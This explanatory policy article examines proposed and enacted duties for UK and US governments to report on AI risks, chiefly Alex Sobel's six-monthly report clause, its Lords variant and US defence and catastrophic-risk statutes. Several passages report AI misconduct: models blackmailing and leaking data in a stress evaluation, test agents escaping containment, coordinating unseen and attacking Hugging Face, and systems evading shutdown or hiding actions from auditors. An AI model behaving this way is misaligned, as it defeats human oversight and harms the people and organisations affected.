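# Statutory duties to report on AI loss-of-control and superintelligence risks: what periodic government assessments would need to cover

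## Why legislators want governments to report on AI risks

A statutory reporting duty legally requires a government body to assess a specified subject and report on it to a legislature, either once or at fixed intervals. Legislators in the United Kingdom and the United States have proposed such duties for the gravest risks of artificial intelligence, and in a few cases have enacted them. These texts repeatedly cover three subjects: states, terrorists and criminals who use AI to do harm; AI systems that escape human control; and superintelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of thinking. The main UK example is a clause proposed by the Labour MP Alex Sobel. *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (Sobel, 2026) would require a minister to report to Parliament every six months on the causes of AI emergencies.

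### What a reporting duty consists of

A mandate, the text that creates a reporting duty, must specify who reports, on what, how often and to whom. Some mandates add a duty to respond, which requires someone to act or explain something once the report is out.

Sobel wanted to amend a government bill extending the UK's cyber-security rules to new sectors, and MPs from several parties tried to add reporting duties to it during 2026. TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 5* (2026) has the text of one attempt, from the committee stage in February. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) has others, from the Commons debate of 16 June. All of them would place the duty on the Secretary of State, the senior minister in charge of a department, but they otherwise vary a good deal.

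| Provision | Subject | Interval | Recipient | Duty to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New clause 5 (committee, February) | Government's progress on its own cyber-resilience | At least every 12 months | Parliament | Explain each missed deadline and set a new one |
| New clause 6 (Commons, June) | Possible changes to the Computer Misuse Act | Once, after a review within 12 months | Parliament | State which changes the government intends to make |
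| New clause 15 (Commons, June) | Cyber risk from hostile foreign powers | Every year | Parliament, with secret material going to a committee | None |
| Clause 40 (already in the Bill) | How the legislation is working | Up to five years | Published | None |

The interval between reports matters more for AI than for most subjects. Written evidence to the UK Parliament on the Bill objected that five years is too long, citing a government finding that relevant AI capabilities double roughly every eight months. At that rate, a capability grows by a factor of about 1.7 between six-monthly reports, 2.8 between annual ones and 180 between five-yearly ones. Capability on a test is not the same as risk in the world, but a five-year-old report would describe technology that is no longer in use.

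Who receives the report determines how much it can contain. A document laid before Parliament (formally presented to it) becomes public, so new clause 15 would send anything that might damage national security to the Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of parliamentarians who oversee the intelligence agencies. The exact wording of assurances about scrutiny matters, as a complaint about a different part of the Bill shows. Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026) opens with that complaint, from the Conservative spokesman, Ben Spencer. He had asked whether some mechanism of Parliament would be able to scrutinise security directions that the government redacts, and the minister had answered yes. The minister later wrote only that alternatives such as private reading rooms "could be used".

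### Three documents that people confuse

A government's periodic assessment is due on a fixed schedule, whether or not anything has gone wrong. It covers past and future developments across a whole field, and a minister submits it to the legislature.

Some proposals would also require developers to report to government. Developers are the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and they know things about those models that officials cannot see from outside. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative peer, told the Lords in January 2026 that companies should have to report what they are doing with AI and submit to audit (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The House of Lords Library, which briefs peers before debates, lists several research bodies that want something similar. For example, the Ada Lovelace Institute has called for reporting obligations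 on developers, and a RAND study commissioned by the UK government advised governments to consider mandatory reporting.

An emergency notice follows an event and has a short deadline. Under Sobel's clause, a minister who ordered a data centre or an AI system to shut down would have seven days to give Parliament the reasons. Companies that run essential services also send such notices to their regulators after a cyber incident. In the February committee, as TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026) records, Spencer proposed that companies also report in those notices whether the incident involved a kind of machine-learning failure new to the sector. The wording covered near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not.

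The periodic assessment depends on the other two for much of its evidence. The written evidence on the Bill included a complaint that the Bill did not require anyone to share incident data with the UK's own AI testing body, which cannot recognise patterns of threat without such data. An amendment in June would have closed that gap by requiring the national incident-response team to pass on technical details within 72 hours. If a legislature enacts only the periodic duty, nobody is obliged to supply the evidence that a minister must summarise.

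### The subjects of the reports

Hostile use is the most familiar of the subjects. The AI does what its user wants, and the harm comes from the user's intent, as when a fraudster has a chatbot write a convincing text message that appears to come from your bank. The same is true at larger scale. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5's Warning on a 'New Era' of Security Threats* (2026) describes a news broadcast with an AI-generated anchor in a helmet and combat fatigues, which supporters of the so-called Islamic State put out after the 2024 attack on a Russian concert venue. Analysts of hostile use try to measure uplift, which is how much better a person or group does at a harmful task with AI than without it.

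Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Suppose a firm lets software approve its invoices. A year later, nobody on the staff can explain why a given payment went through or remembers how to do the job by hand, and the firm is afraid to switch the software off. The House of Lords Library, drawing on the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, calls this the passive route: people stop exercising oversight because the system is too fast or opaque, or because they trust it too much. On the active route, the system itself undermines control, as if the invoice software hid some of its payments from the auditor. This may happen because someone designed the system to do it, or because of misalignment, which means that an AI behaves in ways its makers did not intend.

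Superintelligence can be compared to a good chess app, which will beat an ordinary player with moves the player cannot predict. Chess is a narrow skill, and so is predicting the shapes of proteins, where the crossbench peer Lord Tarassenko told the Lords that AI had already passed human ability. The mandates concern a system that would have the same advantage over people in nearly everything, including persuasion, hacking and strategy. Sobel argues in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* that no country could use such a system as a weapon, because the system itself would threaten the country that built it. On this view, the danger from superintelligence is closer to loss of control than to hostile use. The bills differ in how they define superintelligence and loss of control.

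Most of the technical evidence on these risks comes from evaluations, which are structured tests of an AI model. Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, such as breaking into a computer network, while propensity evaluations measure what it tends to do when it has a choice. The Lords Library cites a propensity evaluation in which researchers gave models harmless business goals inside a simulated company and put them under stress. Some models resorted to blackmail and leaked sensitive information.

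The UK government's main tester of AI models is the AI Security Institute (AISI), launched in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in February 2025. It also designs ways for people to keep control of systems they do not fully trust, and funds research on making models do what people intend. Tarassenko pointed out in January 2026 that the institute's safety testing depended on voluntary agreements with AI companies. The government had said a year earlier that it intended to put the institute on a statutory footing.

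### Why demand grew in 2025 and 2026

Concern about machines escaping control is as old as computer science, but in October 2025 it came from the head of MI5, the domestic security service. In an annual speech on threats to the country, Sir Ken McCallum raised the prospect of "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". He said he was not describing a Hollywood scenario, but that it would be reckless to ignore the potential for harm. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, quoted the remark in a question for debate in the Lords on 8 January 2026, asking what the government was doing to keep advanced AI controllable. On 29 January Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked about an international moratorium on superintelligence. ControlAI, a campaign group, was involved in much of this. It supported Hunt, and its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says that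 it worked with Sobel on the clause. ControlAI wants a ban on superintelligence, and Sobel has since announced a bill to impose one, so some backers of a reporting duty see it as a step towards something much stronger. MPs also had few other ways to act on their concerns. In 2024 Labour had promised binding rules for the biggest AI developers, but no such bill existed at the turn of 2026, which may be why the reporting proposals appeared in a bill about cyber-security.

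In its briefing for the January debate, the Lords Library wrote that experts agreed current AI systems could not undermine human control. But that summer OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Members of Congress from both parties proposed bills, and in September the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower development, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* President Trump called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a hoax. The MI5 chief, McCallum, returned to the subject on 13 October 2026. LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail* quotes him as saying that the service had caught terrorists trying to use AI to plan attacks, and that people have no historical experience of an opponent able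 to out-think them. He also announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre inside MI5, whose job is to "separate the bluster from the realities", as Rediff's *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (2026) reports. Such a centre serves the government first, so a reporting duty would put some version of its conclusions before Parliament as well.

### The arguments on each side

Supporters of a duty want a regular public record. Officials choose when to give speeches and press interviews and which topics to cover, so their statements are hard to compare over time. Reports on a fixed subject at fixed intervals would be easier for legislators to compare and ask about. A duty to report can also force a government to collect figures it otherwise wouldn't. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, said in the June debate that she had spent seven years asking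 how far departments depend on two American cloud companies. The government does not track this, and Onwurah asked the minister how he intended to assess a threat that nobody was measuring.

A reporting duty would also make the government take a position. In December 2025 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that loss of control "is taken seriously by many experts and warrants close attention". He was relaying other people's views without committing the government to one of its own. A minister who had to sign an assessment twice a year would find it harder to avoid stating a view, and readers could later check whether the assessment was accurate.

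Narayan, the minister, made most of the case against reporting duties during the February committee, in reply to clauses on foreign cyber threats and foreign ownership, and the objections apply fairly directly to AI. Narayan said that checking who owns thousands of regulated companies within six months would take officials away from protecting them. The minister also argued that a published list of weaknesses would help the country's enemies, and that a version safe to publish would contain little. Spencer replied that the Intelligence and Security Committee exists to receive what cannot be published. Narayan's other objection was that the government already made such assessments and told the public what it could through the National Cyber Security Centre. When Spencer asked for an annual report on the government's own cyber-resilience, Narayan replied that ministers had already adopted a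 duty to report twice a year, and the committee rejected Spencer's clause by nine votes to six. This objection about duplication is harder to dismiss, though a statutory duty would last until Parliament repealed it, while ministers can drop a commitment they made themselves.

False precision is a concern more specific to AI. Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, told the Lords in January that reviews of expert opinion put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at between 5% and 20%. Such figures summarise beliefs and are not based on a record of past cases. Experts also disagree widely. Tarassenko contrasted Geoffrey Hinton, who thinks superintelligence may be close, with Yann LeCun, who thinks it is a long way off and will need a different technology. A government that published a single figure would give it more authority than the evidence supports, and a deadline every six months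 adds to the pressure to publish one.

Finally, a government can offer a report instead of acting. In a small example from the February committee, Spencer wanted the government to review whether more industries needed centres for sharing information about cyber-attacks. Narayan replied that the formal review under clause 40, which can be five years away, would cover the Bill's information-sharing provisions. Spencer objected that clause 40 only required the Secretary of State to carry out a review and gave no further direction, but the objection failed.

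## The six-monthly report proposed in the UK Parliament

New clause 12, the amendment that Sobel proposed to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, has twelve subsections. The first ten deal with a power to shut down AI systems, or the data centres they run on, in an emergency, and the last two contain the reporting duty. By 3 June 2026 eleven other MPs had signed the amendment, according to UK Parliament's *Alex Sobel's amendment* (2026): seven from Labour, two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru and one independent.

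### What the minister would have to produce

The first report would be due within six months of the section taking legal effect (commencement), and further reports would follow every six months. The clause sets no date for commencement and no end date for the reports. Acts often leave commencement to ministers, so the first report could come well after the Bill became law.

The government would have to give Parliament two reports a year even if it never made the regulations on shutdown powers. In the text published by Westminster Brief, the Secretary of State "must" prepare the report, while regulations "may" give the Secretary of State those powers.

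Each report would cover "the causes and potential causes of AI security or operational emergencies". Because potential causes count, the minister would have to report even if no emergency had ever occurred. Three subjects are compulsory:

- hostile uses of AI by states and others
- the capabilities of autonomous AI systems for cyber-attacks
- the development of AI systems that can escape human oversight, including "superintelligent AI"

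These are a minimum. A minister could add accidents, such as a faulty AI tool that brings down the power company relying on it.

### What counts as an emergency

The report is about the causes of emergencies, so its scope depends largely on how an emergency is defined. An emergency exists when the Secretary of State has reasonable grounds to believe that there is a compromised network, that an AI system caused or contributed to the compromise, and that the compromise poses a catastrophic risk.

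The network must be "relevant". Other amendments to the Bill use that term for systems belonging to operators of essential services, certain digital service providers, certain firms that manage other companies' IT, and critical suppliers. The Bill does not cover car-making or retail. Victoria Collins, the Liberal Democrat spokesperson, complained about this in the June debate and put the cost of the 2025 cyber-attack on Jaguar Land Rover at between £1.6 billion and £2.1 billion. If an AI system carried out the same attack, there would be no emergency under the clause unless the attack also hit a regulated organisation.

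A terrorist using a chatbot to help make a pathogen would also not count as an emergency, however many people died, because nobody would have compromised a network. This is a serious gap, because the report has to cover hostile uses of AI. A minister could still include biological weapons, but would have no reason to under the definition.

The condition about AI is much looser. The system can act "through autonomous or non-autonomous means", so the definition covers both an AI tool directed by a criminal and a system that acts by itself. The AI also only needs to have contributed. A gang's break-in to a hospital network by conventional means would arguably meet this condition if a chatbot had written the email that got them in.

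The clause defines a catastrophic risk as one with a "reasonable likelihood" of causing or contributing to any of three outcomes: large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services, significant damage to the country's security, defence or intelligence capabilities, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. Sobel told the Commons that this matched the high-impact threshold in the national risk register, the government's public list of the main dangers to the country (Hansard, 2026). Melanie Ward, a Labour supporter of the clause, called it the register's most serious level of risk (Hansard, 2026). But the clause does not mention the register and gives no figure for deaths, cost or duration.

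Sobel's own example shows how much room this leaves for interpretation. In 2024 a ransomware attack on Synnovis, which runs laboratory tests for the NHS, disrupted more than 11,000 outpatient appointments and cost at least £32.7 million. Successive ministers could reasonably disagree about whether that was large-scale disruption to an essential service, and their reports would then cover different things.

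### Models that nobody has released

The AI system must also be one "used or deployed by a data centre", which the clause defines as made available either to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers and operators of essential services. A model that a developer is still testing in-house meets neither condition. Read literally, the clause would not count it as an emergency if such a model broke out of its test environment and disabled a hospital network.

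The attack by OpenAI's test models on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was partly similar and came a month after the debate. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* describes about 1,200 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, which were supposed to have no contact with one another. They found a way to communicate through a message board and exchanged 70,000 messages and files over several days without anyone noticing. About 700 of them then carried out the attack. This would almost certainly not have been an emergency under new clause 12, because the agents were under test and the victim was very different from a British hospital or power station.

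The models that MPs discussed in June also fit the definition poorly. Sobel said that Anthropic had not released its Claude Mythos model to the public because its hacking abilities were so strong. An unreleased model is "used or deployed" only if operators of essential services have it. Ward added that the US government had just imposed export controls on two other Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because it had decided that nobody outside the United States should have access. By Ward's account, British users had lost the access that would have brought those models within the definition.

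The compulsory subjects suggest a wider report, because they include the "development" of systems that can escape oversight, and development comes before release. A minister who wanted a short report could argue that development matters only once it has led to a released system that might cause an emergency. But that reading would make the word "development" almost redundant, and courts generally prefer to give every word in a statute some effect.

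Sobel seems to have intended the wider reading. Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026) records him telling MPs on 2 June that the amendment was aimed at AI-driven cyber-attacks and at anyone using UK data centres to develop superintelligence. If that reading is right, the reporting duty is broader than the shutdown power, because the minister would have to tell Parliament about dangerous unreleased models but could not use the clause to switch them off.

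Sobel referred to UK data centres. That limit makes sense for the shutdown power, because a British minister can only enforce a shutdown in Britain. It makes much less sense for the report, since an attack on a British hospital can come from servers anywhere, and a superintelligent system built abroad would be no less of a threat. The three compulsory subjects have no geographical limit, so a minister who left out foreign developments would be adding a restriction that isn't there.

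### The version in the House of Lords

In August 2026 two peers, the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones and the crossbencher Baroness Kidron, proposed their own version. The UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) contains the text. The main change is in the definition of an emergency, which covers an AI system "operating from data centres or deployed on a substantial scale". Because of the "or", the definition would include an unreleased model being tested in a data centre, even if nobody outside the company could use it.

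The reporting duty hardly changes, with the same interval and the same three compulsory subjects. But the wider definition of an emergency makes the report easier to write, because the minister no longer has to cover development under a definition limited to emergencies caused by released systems. The definition still requires a compromised network, so it would exclude a biological attack planned with a chatbot.

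New clause 12 would make data-centre operators install the equipment needed for a shutdown, keep secure lines open to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. The Lords version would extend these duties to "AI providers", meaning anyone who deploys AI systems on a substantial scale. Both versions would make it an offence not to comply, but only the Lords version sets a penalty, of up to two years in prison.

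Two separate amendments from Kidron bear on the report. The first would add AI products and services to the digital services that the Bill regulates. Its stated purpose was to find out whether the Bill already covered large language models and chatbots. Nine months after ministers introduced the Bill, a peer who follows the subject closely could not tell whether it applied to AI companies' main products. The second would set "red lines" for AI systems, such as evading shutdown or copying themselves without human involvement, and would require AISI to assess and approve regulated AI products before anyone in the UK could use them. This goes well beyond a reporting duty, but it would give whoever wrote the six-monthly report regular test results on two of its three compulsory subjects.

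### What neither version settles

Both versions place the duty on "the Secretary of State", which in British law can mean any minister with that title. The department that introduced the Bill no longer exists, and Mondaq reports that the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport has taken the Bill over. Whichever minister held the duty would depend on specialists in AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre and the intelligence agencies, but neither version names any of them as author or requires the minister to consult them.

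The proposal sets no method or minimum length for the report. The minister must report on the causes of an emergency but need not say how likely they are. The minister could therefore comply by describing a dozen ways in which an emergency might arise, without ranking them or saying whether any had become more likely since the last report.

The most serious omission is probably the lack of any power to collect evidence. Neither version lets the minister require a developer to hand over test results or describe a model in training. Companies would have to report incidents only as part of the "post-mortem" that must follow a shutdown, so the government could compel information about a dangerous system only after it had switched something off. Lord Tarassenko proposed three amendments in the autumn related to statutory powers for AISI, which might have helped.

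Neither version has an exception for secret information. Because the report would be public, officials who knew of a specific weakness in the electricity grid would have to publish it or leave it out. Most would leave it out, and readers could not tell, because the minister would not have to say that anything was missing.

Nobody would have to respond to the six-monthly report, even if its findings were alarming. After a shutdown order, the minister must take all reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House, but Sobel did not attach the same requirement to the report.

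### Other reports proposed for the same Bill

Two other proposals for regular reports are more precise than new clause 12 in several of these respects.

| Proposal | What the minister must report | Timing | Secret material |
|---|---|---|---|
| New clause 12 and the Lords version | Causes and potential causes of AI emergencies | Every six months | No provision |
| New clause 15 (Commons) | Cyber risk from hostile foreign powers, including whether it comes from abroad or from foreign-controlled sites in the UK | Annual review, with a report within three months | Goes to a parliamentary committee |
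| Annual report on incident volumes (Lords) | Number of incidents by sector and type of organisation, number of significant ones, main types and causes | Within four months of the end of each year | Minister may withhold it |

Clement-Jones's proposed report on incident volumes would be the easiest to write. Under the Bill, companies must notify their regulator within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident and send a fuller report within 72 hours, so most of the work would be counting. Two people working separately from the same notices should get the same totals, which is not true of anything in new clause 12. However, the proposal has no separate category for AI, so a rise in attacks by autonomous systems would appear only in the summary of causes, if at all.

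The count would also depend on which events companies have to notify. The Bill treats an event as an incident if it is "capable of having" an adverse effect. Baroness Neville-Jones proposed changing this to "likely to have", which would exclude near misses first. Near misses may be most of the evidence about AI systems that misbehave but do no lasting damage.

Clause 40 of the Bill already provides for a review of whether the legislation works, but that review would not have to discuss AI. Collins tried in the Commons to shorten the maximum gap between the review's reports from five years to three, and Clement-Jones proposed the same in the Lords. Even with a three-year gap, Parliament would receive six reports under new clause 12 for every one under clause 40.

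### What happened in Parliament

MPs debated new clause 12 on 16 June 2026, and almost all of the argument concerned the shutdown power. Sobel gave the six-monthly report one sentence, mentioning hostile use and autonomous cyber-attacks but not systems that escape oversight. He spent longer defending the shutdown power. He said that the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 already allows drastic intervention in extreme cases, that only a handful of data centres would need new equipment, and that the damage from one major AI-driven incident could far exceed the cost. Operators could challenge an order in the High Court. Ward argued that people must be able to switch off dangerous systems and that "currently we cannot". She praised the requirement to report to Parliament within seven days of a shutdown but did not mention the six-monthly report.

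Narayan, the AI minister, answered that the Bill already contained the necessary power. If an actual or threatened compromise of a regulated organisation's systems put national security at risk, the Secretary of State could issue a direction to the organisation. The direction might require it to isolate an AI model and stop using it. Narayan described these powers as a proportionate backstop that took account of regulated companies' need for stability.

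This is a reasonable answer to part of Sobel's case. The government's power is broader in one way, because a threat is enough to trigger it, while new clause 12 requires a network to have been compromised already. But a hospital that disconnects a model does not stop it from running elsewhere. The Bill also regulates data centres, so a minister could perhaps direct one to shut down, but Narayan did not say so. He also did not respond to Sobel's practical point that an order to shut down a data centre is of little use unless the operator has the equipment and has practised. Sobel asked for a meeting to discuss it, and Narayan agreed.

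Narayan said nothing about the six-monthly report. He wrote to MPs on 14 July to follow up questions from the debate, but Parliament's web page for the Bill lists the letter's subjects as the food sector and internet-connected components. The nearest thing to a government position is his objection to new clause 15, the annual report on hostile states, which he told MPs in June would "simply duplicate existing assessments". Ministers might well object to an AI report on the same grounds, but the argument would be weaker unless they could point to an existing assessment that covers loss of control and superintelligence, and Narayan did not mention one.

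Sobel had said in his speech that he would not push the clause to a vote, which he would very probably have lost. New clause 15 did not go to a vote either, but Hansard records that MPs rejected its companion, a register of hostile states, by 258 votes to 151. They also rejected, by 246 votes to 162, an amendment to stop regulators sharing data with countries that cannot guarantee a fair trial. It would have required an annual report to Parliament on those decisions. The Commons passed the Bill the same day, without new clause 12.

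The Bill had its main Lords debate on 14 July and was in Grand Committee on 1 and 3 September. Grand Committees do not hold votes, so the Clement-Jones and Kidron version could not have passed there against the government's wishes. Peers in that position usually withdraw an amendment and decide whether to bring it back at the next stage. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026), issued on 4 September, starts at clause 37, so peers had by then gone past clause 29, where the AI clause would have gone.

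On 12 October the government announced that it would explore strengthening the Bill against AI risks and look at how companies could report near misses, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). A week later it proposed its own amendment, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes as a way to learn from AI-related security incidents and prevent repeats. The amendment could give ministers better information, but it is not a duty to report to Parliament on a fixed timetable.

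In early December 2026 the Bill is close to becoming law. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords are due to consider the Commons' response on 7 December (Business Quarter, *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges*, 2026). The two Houses can now only settle their remaining disagreements. Unless peers added a requirement for a six-monthly AI report before the Bill returned to the Commons, the report's supporters will need another bill.

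## What the US Congress has asked for

By the time MPs debated Sobel's clause, Congress had enacted several reporting duties. The Pentagon must send Congress a report on advanced AI by 31 January 2027, and the Department of Homeland Security must report every ten years on threats that could set back civilisation. Neither law mentions AI systems that escape human control. The closest American counterpart to Sobel's report is proposed in a 2025 Senate bill, S. 2938, which would require the Department of Energy to test the most powerful models and report to Congress at least once a year.

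| Mandate | Who reports | Subject | Interval | Recipient | Power to obtain evidence | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, 2022 (law) | Secretary of Homeland Security, with the head of the emergency agency FEMA | Catastrophic and existential threats, including emerging technologies | Within one year, then every ten years | Four committees of Congress | None over companies; must consult experts and other departments | None |
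| Defence act for fiscal 2025 (law) | Department of Defense | Its approval and use of lethal autonomous weapons | Every year | Defence committees | Its own records | 31 December 2029 |
| Defence act for fiscal 2026, section 1535 (law) | Deputy Secretary of Defense | Advanced AI and its use by adversaries | Once, by 31 January 2027 | Defence committees; the unclassified part is public | None over companies | 31 December 2027 |
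| S. 2938 (proposed) | Secretary of Energy | Test results, superintelligence and options for federal oversight | Within 360 days, then at least yearly | Congress | Developers must hand over code, data and model weights | Seven years after enactment |
| Foushee amendment (proposed) | Secretary of Defense | Catastrophic risks from the Pentagon's own AI | Within 180 days, then a yearly certification | Committees of Congress, with a public summary | No new power over developers | None |

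### The Pentagon's committee on advanced AI

Congress passes a defence authorization act every year, so legislators often attach measures to it that might not pass alone. *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law and AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), counts nearly two dozen provisions on AI in the act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. Section 1535 required the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, had proposed an earlier version under the name "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" (U.S. Congress, 2025).

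Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people at most mental tasks, so it overlaps with the looser definitions of superintelligence. Section 1535 uses the term repeatedly without defining it. When the text appeared, DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* used a definition from IBM.

The full text, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), gives the committee six tasks. Two are to assess where US adversaries' use of AI is heading, including any attempt to build AGI, and to work out how to defend against it. The other four, which concern the Pentagon itself, are to forecast which technologies might lead to AGI, write a policy for systems more advanced than any that now exist, study how such systems would affect military commanders, and plan how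 to adopt them.

The committee's explicit tasks address loss of control only indirectly. The plan for adopting advanced AI must assess whether commanders could maintain oversight of the AI and whether people could override it, which covers systems the Pentagon has installed. The tasks would not cover a model that escaped from a developer's test environment, although the committee could include that under "risk mitigation".

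The committee must therefore plan for the use of advanced AI and judge its dangers in the same report. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) mentions strategy, technology and resources in its summary of section 1535, but not risk. In January 2026 the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, said in a memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". On 5 December, eight weeks before the report was due, he asked Congress to help American companies "leapfrog in superintelligence or risk peril", according to Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*. Hegseth's deputy must submit the report and would find it hard to recommend slowing down.

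The Institute for Law and AI's main criticism is that the committee may lack the time and resources to do its work. The Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff chair it, and most of its members are almost as senior. It has to meet only once every three months, so Basumallik and colleagues calculated that it might meet just three or four times before its report was due. Congress gave it no dedicated staff or budget. Busy members may hand the work to subordinates, who could write something that satisfies the law but leaves the hardest disagreements for later. The committee will also exist for eleven months after its report with nothing more to deliver. Basumallik and colleagues still saw some promise in it, because a deadline from Congress can force a large department to plan for something it would otherwise neglect, and the Pentagon has used similar committees to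 speed up work on software and autonomous systems.

An October 2026 audit by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, suggests that the concern about capacity is justified. It examined the Pentagon's programme for making its AI safe and trustworthy. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office in charge had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. The programme's coordinating council, an existing body with a narrower job than the new committee's, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), and officials blamed other priorities. Four parts of the department told the auditors that during the gap they had run into problems that a working council could have helped with.

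As of 30 June 2026, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public document showing that the Pentagon had set up the new committee or that the committee had met. The law does not require the Pentagon to announce either, so the lack of documents is only weak evidence that neither has happened. The report itself may be the first public evidence that the committee exists.

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, stressed the committee's importance for competition with China in a letter to Hegseth of 3 March, published in the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026). He asked for a staff briefing within 60 days. He also wanted the committee to identify China's most influential people in AI, examine the country's security practices and consider how someone might sabotage a frontier model, according to Axios'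 *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026). If the committee follows his lead, hostile states will take up even more of the report.

Unlike Sobel's clause, Section 1535 deals with secrecy. The Deputy Secretary must publish an unclassified report, and may give Congress secret material in a classified annex, a separate part for cleared readers.

The Pentagon already has one annual reporting duty related to human control. Under the defence act for fiscal 2025, it must tell Congress which lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. The act for fiscal 2026 also requires it to notify Congress within 30 days of waiving its policy on such weapons. But that policy concerns how much judgment people exercise over the use of force, and a weapon can comply with it without any evidence about whether more general AI systems would stay under control.

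Section 1533 of the 2026 act could also eventually supply some of that evidence. It requires a Pentagon team to assess the department's major AI systems by January 2028 and to brief Congress after each main step. However, "major" excludes systems with fewer than 500 users a year and systems still in research or testing. As with Sobel's clause, the most advanced systems may fall outside the definition because hardly anyone uses them yet.

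### A report on catastrophes every ten years

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act became law on 23 December 2022. Under the text in the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Homeland Security had to report to Congress within a year and must report again "every 10 years thereafter", so the next report is due by December 2033. Ten years is a reasonable interval for asteroids and supervolcanoes, which the Act also covers, but at the eight-month doubling rate cited in the British evidence, AI capabilities would grow about 33,000-fold between reports.

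The Act does not name AI, but its last example of a catastrophic threat is "intentional or accidental threats arising from the use and development of emerging technologies". That wording is broad enough to cover both hostile use and loss of control. Each report must contain a comprehensive list of potential threats, even very unlikely ones, so a secretary could hardly leave AI out.

In other respects the Act is much more demanding than Sobel's clause. Each report must give expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences estimated separately. It must do the same for each of the most worrying threats, where this is "reasonably feasible and credible", and forecast whether the overall risk will rise or fall over the next ten years. The secretary must also explain what limits the assessment and what research, money or legal powers would improve it, which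 makes it harder to present a gap in the evidence as reassuring.

Homeland Security commissioned the first assessment from RAND, a research organisation that runs a centre for the department. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covered AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. It was published around the end of October 2024 (RAND's newsletter of 31 October 2024, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk*; Pielke, 2024, *Global Existential Risks*), about ten months late.

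For each hazard, the researchers summarised what was known about its likelihood, consequences and causes, and whether the risk would change in the next decade. They could give a precise estimate for supervolcanoes, about one supereruption every 15,000 years, because geologists have a record of past eruptions. Estimates for a nuclear war this century ranged from negligible to more than 80%. The researchers gave no figure for AI. They called the likelihood of an AI-enabled catastrophe "deeply uncertain" and found little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling.

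Willis and colleagues concluded that AI's most significant effect might be to make other catastrophes worse, including nuclear war and pandemics. They also thought it could destabilise governments, economies and critical infrastructure, and might lead to "human disempowerment". They found that global catastrophic risk had been rising and would probably continue to rise. They could not say with any confidence how much the risk from AI was changing, which was one of the things Congress most needed to know.

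They did list ways to reduce the danger. Governments could require human oversight of AI decisions in high-risk areas, ensure that operators can modify or withdraw a system that goes wrong, or pause development until safety protocols exist. For response and recovery, they listed measures such as evacuations and food stockpiles for other hazards, but marked AI "not applicable" because the possible course of events was too uncertain. This leaves a gap, because the Act also requires officials to plan for the basic needs of people affected by a catastrophe.

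The assessment openly stated its limits, and a number would have been hard to justify in 2024. It is now mainly of historical interest. By the summer of 2026, an assessor could study a real case, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's test models. Expert estimates had also become easier to find. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. Such figures would meet the Act's call for expert estimates, but they would not fill the gap in evidence that RAND described.

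RAND has also published newer work, including a September 2026 paper on American strategy for superintelligence, listed on its web page *The Center on AI, Security, and Technology*. RAND introduces the paper there with the remark that a growing number of experts think superintelligence is possible. But the paper is not an assessment under the Act. Homeland Security could update the official assessment early, though the reporting timetable does not require it to do so before 2033.

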